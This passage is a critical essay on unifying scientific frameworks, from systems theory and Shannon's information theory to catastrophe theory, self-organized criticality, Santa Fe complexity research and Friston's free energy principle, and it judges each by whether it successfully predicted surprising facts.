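where x grows at a rate set by r until it approaches a ceiling K. It describes bacteria in a dish, and also a chemical reaction whose product speeds up its own formation. In both cases growth is fastest when x is half of K.

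In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted this curve to past censuses of the United States and found a ceiling of about 197 million people. Their curve came within about 2% of the 1950 census, but the population passed 200 million in 1967 and kept growing. A chemist knows that the reaction stops at K because the raw material runs out. Pearl and Reed inferred K from the shape of the curve, without knowing what would hold the population there.

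The economist Kenneth Boulding, who helped found a society for general systems research, warned in 1956 that we lose content as we generalize, so we can say almost nothing that applies to practically everything. Twenty years later, David Berlinski argued in *On Systems Analysis* that general systems theory had this fault. It defined a system as a set of related elements, which covers nearly anything, and its mathematics contributed very little. Its growth equations have lasted, but chemists and ecologists already had them.

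### Shannon's warning

Information theory has a much stronger core. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, defined the entropy of a source that produces symbols with probabilities pᵢ as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If four symbols have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, H is 1.75 bits. Shannon proved that no lossless code can store a long message from such a source in fewer than 1.75 bits per symbol on average. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 reaches this limit. He also proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which people can send messages with as few errors as they like. A line that flips 11% of its bits at random has a capacity of about half a bit for each bit sent.

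These theorems apply to a telephone wire, a disc or a strand of DNA used to store data, as long as we know the relevant probabilities. Monoskop's *Information theory* notes that David Huffman's 1952 method for building efficient codes later became popular in compression software.

Others soon wanted information theory to do more. Weaver (1949) wrote in *Scientific American* that the technical problem of communication also bore on meaning and on how messages affect people. *TMI*, a chapter of a biography of Shannon, describes a 1953 *Fortune* article that ranked the theory with relativity. Shannon had read a draft and asked the writer to be more modest. In 1955 the chairman of an engineers' group on information theory asked its members whether they should expand into management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

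Shannon (1956) argued in *The Bandwagon* that information theory had been oversold and that its prosperity could "collapse overnight" once people realised that a few exciting words didn't solve their problems. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but applying them was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain", because someone had to form hypotheses and test them there. Five years later his colleague John Pierce looked back on some of the efforts to apply the theory elsewhere and judged that much of the work was "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas" (quoted in Mind Hacks, *information theory and psychology*, 2016).

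One application in psychology shows what Shannon had in mind. In 1952 William Hick measured how quickly people pressed the right key when one of several lights came on. Each doubling of the number of lights added roughly the same delay, as if people processed information at a fixed number of bits per second. In 1959 J. A. Leonard made the keys vibrate, so people only had to press with the finger that felt the vibration. Extra choices now added almost no delay. Hick's result is still useful to designers of menus and control panels, but Leonard's experiment showed that the delay depends on how naturally the signal fits the response, which Shannon's theory doesn't include.

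### Beams, dogs and embryos

Catastrophe theory was a general mathematics of sudden change. The French mathematician René Thom considered systems that settle wherever some smooth function is lowest. If no more than four factors control the function, then the places where such a system can jump take only seven basic forms. The most popular was the cusp, which has two factors, a and b, and the function

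V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax.

The system rests where the slope of V is zero, so x³ − bx = a. Suppose b is 3 and a starts well below zero. As a increases, x rises gradually to −1. When a passes 2, that resting place disappears and x jumps to 2. If a then decreases, x stays high until a falls below −2, rather than jumping back at 2, and then drops from 1 to −2. If b is zero or negative, x never jumps.

A springy beam behaves like this when someone squeezes its ends until it bows upward and then loads it from above. The squeeze corresponds to b and the load to a. The beam hardly moves until the load reaches a certain size, then snaps downward. Engineers can calculate the beam's elastic energy, which is the function it minimizes, so they know Thom's theorem applies.

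*Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article by the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman, gave a second good example. Michael Berry had used the theory to predict new facts about caustics, the bright patterns that curved surfaces make by bending or reflecting light, and had confirmed them by experiment. Zeeman also rewrote van der Waals's equation for liquids and gases as a cusp, but the cusp has the same wrong critical exponent as the equation, 0.5, because x is ±√b when a is zero.

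Zeeman expected the most important applications of catastrophe theory to be in biology and the social sciences. In his best-known example, rage and fear control a dog's behaviour. A frightened dog that gets steadily angrier will suddenly attack, and an angry dog that gets steadily more frightened will suddenly run away. He applied the same model to nations weighing a threat against the cost of war, and to a sulking child who loses their temper at a sarcastic remark. According to a National Academies book, some enthusiasts expected to predict exactly when the next stock market crash or civil war would happen.

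But Zeeman couldn't write down a function that a dog or a nation minimizes. He suggested that the dog's brain settles into stable states, and conceded that brain waves are cycles, for which nobody had worked out the possible jumps. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, used the war model of Isnard and Zeeman as their main example. They argued that such models only restate that sudden changes happen, without using any deep mathematics.

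Attempts to make catastrophe theory quantitative were worse. In a study of unrest at Gartree Prison in 1972, Zeeman measured tension by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. In *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, Rosser (2003) defends the theory in general but accepts most of the criticism of this study. Thom himself agreed in 1983 that the main complaint about the models' practical inadequacy was well founded.

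Rosser thinks the reaction went too far, and he gives a good example. Zeeman had modelled the stock market as a mixture of traders who know what shares are worth and traders who chase trends. Sussmann and Zahler called the model unscientific because the trend-chasers lacked rational expectations. After the crash of October 1987, economists began to take such traders seriously, and models with both types are now common. Zeeman was right to include both types, although he didn't derive that assumption from Thom's theorem.

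The same is true of his greatest success. In 1976 he and the biologist Jonathan Cooke tried to explain how an embryo's body divides into the segments that later form its vertebrae. They proposed that cells contain a clock, and that a wave of maturation moves slowly from head to tail. Each tick of the clock cuts off the stretch the wave has just crossed, so

segment length = speed of the wave × time between ticks.

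According to *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades*, Cooke and Zeeman originally described the abrupt change in the cells in their clock and wavefront model as a catastrophe. More than 20 years later, biologists found a gene in chick embryos that switches on and off rhythmically in the tissue where the model predicted a clock. *Spatiotemporal control of pattern formation during somitogenesis* calls the model the most influential in the field. The prediction came from the clock and the wave, though, and biologists can use both without knowing any catastrophe theory.

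### Sand and rice

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed self-organized criticality, with an imaginary sandpile as its model. Grains land one at a time on a grid. Whenever a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that fall off the edge are lost. The pile builds up to a state in which one more grain may do nothing or may start an avalanche across the whole grid. The sizes of the avalanches roughly follow a power law. Deepak Dhar proved that the order in which squares topple doesn't affect the final pile.

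Bak noted that earthquakes, stock prices and extinctions show similar patterns and concluded there must be a theory behind them. Horgan (1995) reported in the *Scientific American* article *From Complexity to Perplexity* that Bak's sandpile model might not even describe sand. Sidney Nagel and colleagues in Chicago found that real sandpiles tended to alternate between stillness and large avalanches. Bak replied that other experiments with sand supported him.

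An experiment with rice gave a clearer answer. In 1996 Vidar Frette and colleagues in Oslo fed grains slowly into a narrow pile between two transparent plates and measured the energy that each avalanche released. The energies followed a power law for long grains but not for rounder ones. Round grains roll and keep their momentum, while long ones tend to slide and stop. Self-organized criticality therefore occurs outside a computer, but it depends on grain shape, which the model leaves out.

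The resemblance to earthquakes is weaker evidence than it looks, because seismologists had known for more than 40 years that the number of earthquakes falls with size according to a power law. Horgan compared power laws to the bell curve, which describes both intelligence scores and the brightness of galaxies without implying that they have a common cause.

### The Santa Fe programme

Bak was on the faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, a small research centre in New Mexico that became famous for studying complexity. Horgan quotes a lecture by another member, the computer scientist John Holland, who grouped economies, immune systems, embryos and computer networks as "complex adaptive systems". Holland believed that general principles governed all of them and would point to solutions for problems as different as AIDS and trade balances.

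Horgan found doubters inside the institute. Seth Lloyd had counted at least 31 definitions of complexity. Christopher Langton and Norman Packard had argued that systems compute best at "the edge of chaos", between rigid order and randomness. Melanie Mitchell and James Crutchfield ran similar simulations, and their results didn't support this. Mitchell complained that defenders of the idea kept changing its definition. Jack Cowan, one of the institute's founders, described a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers notice that a simulation looks like something in biology and immediately treat it as a model of the biology.

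The economist Brian Arthur replied that journalists were responsible for 90% of the exaggeration, but that doesn't account for Holland's lecture. Rosser had a better reply to Horgan, who had dismissed cybernetics, catastrophe theory, chaos and complexity together as fads. He answered that all four make real use of nonlinear dynamics, the mathematics of systems whose responses aren't proportional to their causes. But sharing a kind of mathematics falls well short of sharing principles. The physicist Doyne Farmer, in *The Second Law of Organization*, conceded that anything like a broad theory would still require major breakthroughs.

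The programme's methods have been more successful than its theory. Economists use simulations of many interacting traders, partly because of a model that Arthur, Holland and others built at Santa Fe. Engineers use Holland's genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate candidate designs, and in 2006 NASA flew an antenna that such a program had designed. The engineers could test the antenna, so they didn't have to believe that antennas and immune systems obey the same laws.

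### The free energy principle

The most ambitious framework now in use comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Suppose a creature senses o and holds beliefs Q about the hidden cause s. Its variational free energy, in the form that *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) gives, is

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o).

The first term measures how far the creature's beliefs are from the best ones its own model allows. The second, called surprisal, is high when the observation is unlikely under the model. The first term can't be negative, so F is never less than the surprisal.

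For example, suppose a creature hears scratching at a door. Its model gives a probability of 0.3 that a dog is there and scratching, and 0.1 that a cat is. Scratching therefore has a probability of 0.4 and a surprisal of 1.32 bits, and the best belief is a 75% chance of a dog. If the creature thinks a dog and a cat are equally likely, F is 1.53 bits. Improving its beliefs can lower F only to 1.32 bits. After that, it can only act to make what it senses next less surprising.

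The free energy principle is the claim that anything that keeps itself intact will behave as if it were keeping a quantity called free energy low. Friston took the mathematics from machine learning, and *Improving the Minimum Free Energy Principle to the Maximum Information Efficiency Principle* traces it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1993. The mathematics is useful in machine learning because programs can often calculate free energy when they can't calculate exact probabilities. Researchers have since applied the principle to psychiatry, robotics and economics, and *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) extends it to the design of everyday objects.

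Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, argues that no experiment could count against the Bayesian brain hypothesis. Researchers rarely observe a creature's prior beliefs directly, so they often choose whichever priors fit its behaviour. For example, they can say that someone who stays in a dark room expected darkness, or that someone who leaves expected light.

Defenders largely accept the point about the principle itself. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) calls it almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. Only a specific model of what a creature believes can turn out to be wrong. *How to grow a self* quotes a similar defence of Bayesian theories of the mind, that models are falsifiable while frameworks survive by generating useful models. *A framework for the use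 of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) adds that describing an object as if it modelled its surroundings doesn't confuse the description with the object. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), active inference, the theory of perception and action that grew out of the principle, is falsifiable, and researchers have begun to test it against rival theories.

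This defence works, but it gives up most of what made the principle exciting. If a model of eye movements predicts well, it does so because of its assumptions about eye movements. If it fails, researchers can replace it and keep the principle, so neither result tells us much about bacteria or cups. The comparison with physics is also weak. Physicists can measure a ball's mass and the pull of gravity before they predict its path, but nobody has a comparable way to measure a brain's priors. Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, add that the standard form of least action covers only systems that conserve energy, which organisms don't. They conclude that the two principles are analogous in form but not equivalent. Frank, whose own formula also fits every process, finds that the Price equation shows the same balance of forces more clearly.

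### Where the frameworks succeeded

| Framework | Exact core | Successful transfer | Overreach | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Feedback equations, Ashby's limit on control | From guns to a disorder of movement | A science of mind and society | Standard in engineering, mostly under other names |
| General systems theory | Shared equations, such as the logistic | The same growth curve in chemistry and ecology | Laws of all systems | A vocabulary with few results of its own |
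| Information theory | Limits on compression and transmission | From telephone lines to data storage | Meaning, management | Thriving |
| Catastrophe theory | Thom's classification of jumps | From beams to patterns of light | War, prison unrest | Sound mathematics that few other fields use by name |
| Self-organized criticality | Theorems about the model sandpile | To long-grained rice | Every power law in nature | Active in physics, disputed elsewhere |
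| Complex adaptive systems | Little beyond its simulation methods | From breeding to engineering design | One theory of economies and immune systems | A set of methods |
| Free energy principle | F is never less than surprisal | From machine learning to models of perception | Everything that persists | Active and disputed |

The third test, successful prediction of surprising facts, separates the successes from the failures better than the presence of exact mathematics does, since nearly all seven frameworks had some. Wiener and Bigelow asked about the tremor before they knew that it existed. Berry predicted patterns of light that nobody had seen, and Cooke and Zeeman proposed a clock that biologists found decades later. By contrast, Zeeman's account of dogs and Bak's account of earthquakes gave new descriptions of facts that everyone already knew, namely that dogs attack suddenly and that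 small earthquakes are common.

In the successful cases, people could also check the theory's assumptions in the new field independently of the result they wanted to predict. For example, an engineer can measure how often a line flips bits before choosing an error-correcting code for it. But nobody could measure a nation's sense of threat on a scale that determined the level at which it would suddenly go to war.

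### Seven cases are not many

A list of frameworks that people still call unifying will overrepresent failures, because people stop using that label when a unification succeeds completely. Thermodynamics began with steam engines and now covers batteries, cells and stars, but people think of it as just part of physics and chemistry. Rosser mentions a 2003 economic model that uses catastrophe theory without naming it.

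The sample is also small. Even if we counted all seven frameworks as failures and treated them as a random sample, a true success rate of one in three would produce seven failures in a row about 6% of the time. The frameworks aren't independent either. Shannon and Ashby both spoke at the conferences where Wiener and others developed cybernetics, and Friston's principle borrows from information theory.

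The verdict on unifying frameworks depends partly on who chooses the cases. Horgan's list of fads included cybernetics but not information theory, which came out in the same year and did far better. In *Catastrophe Theory*, Sussmann (1976) said that he had chosen which applications to examine based on his philosophical biases and his interest in the social sciences. He covered political science, sociology and economics but left out physics, where the theory works best. The record in the table would look worse with memetics added and better with thermodynamics.
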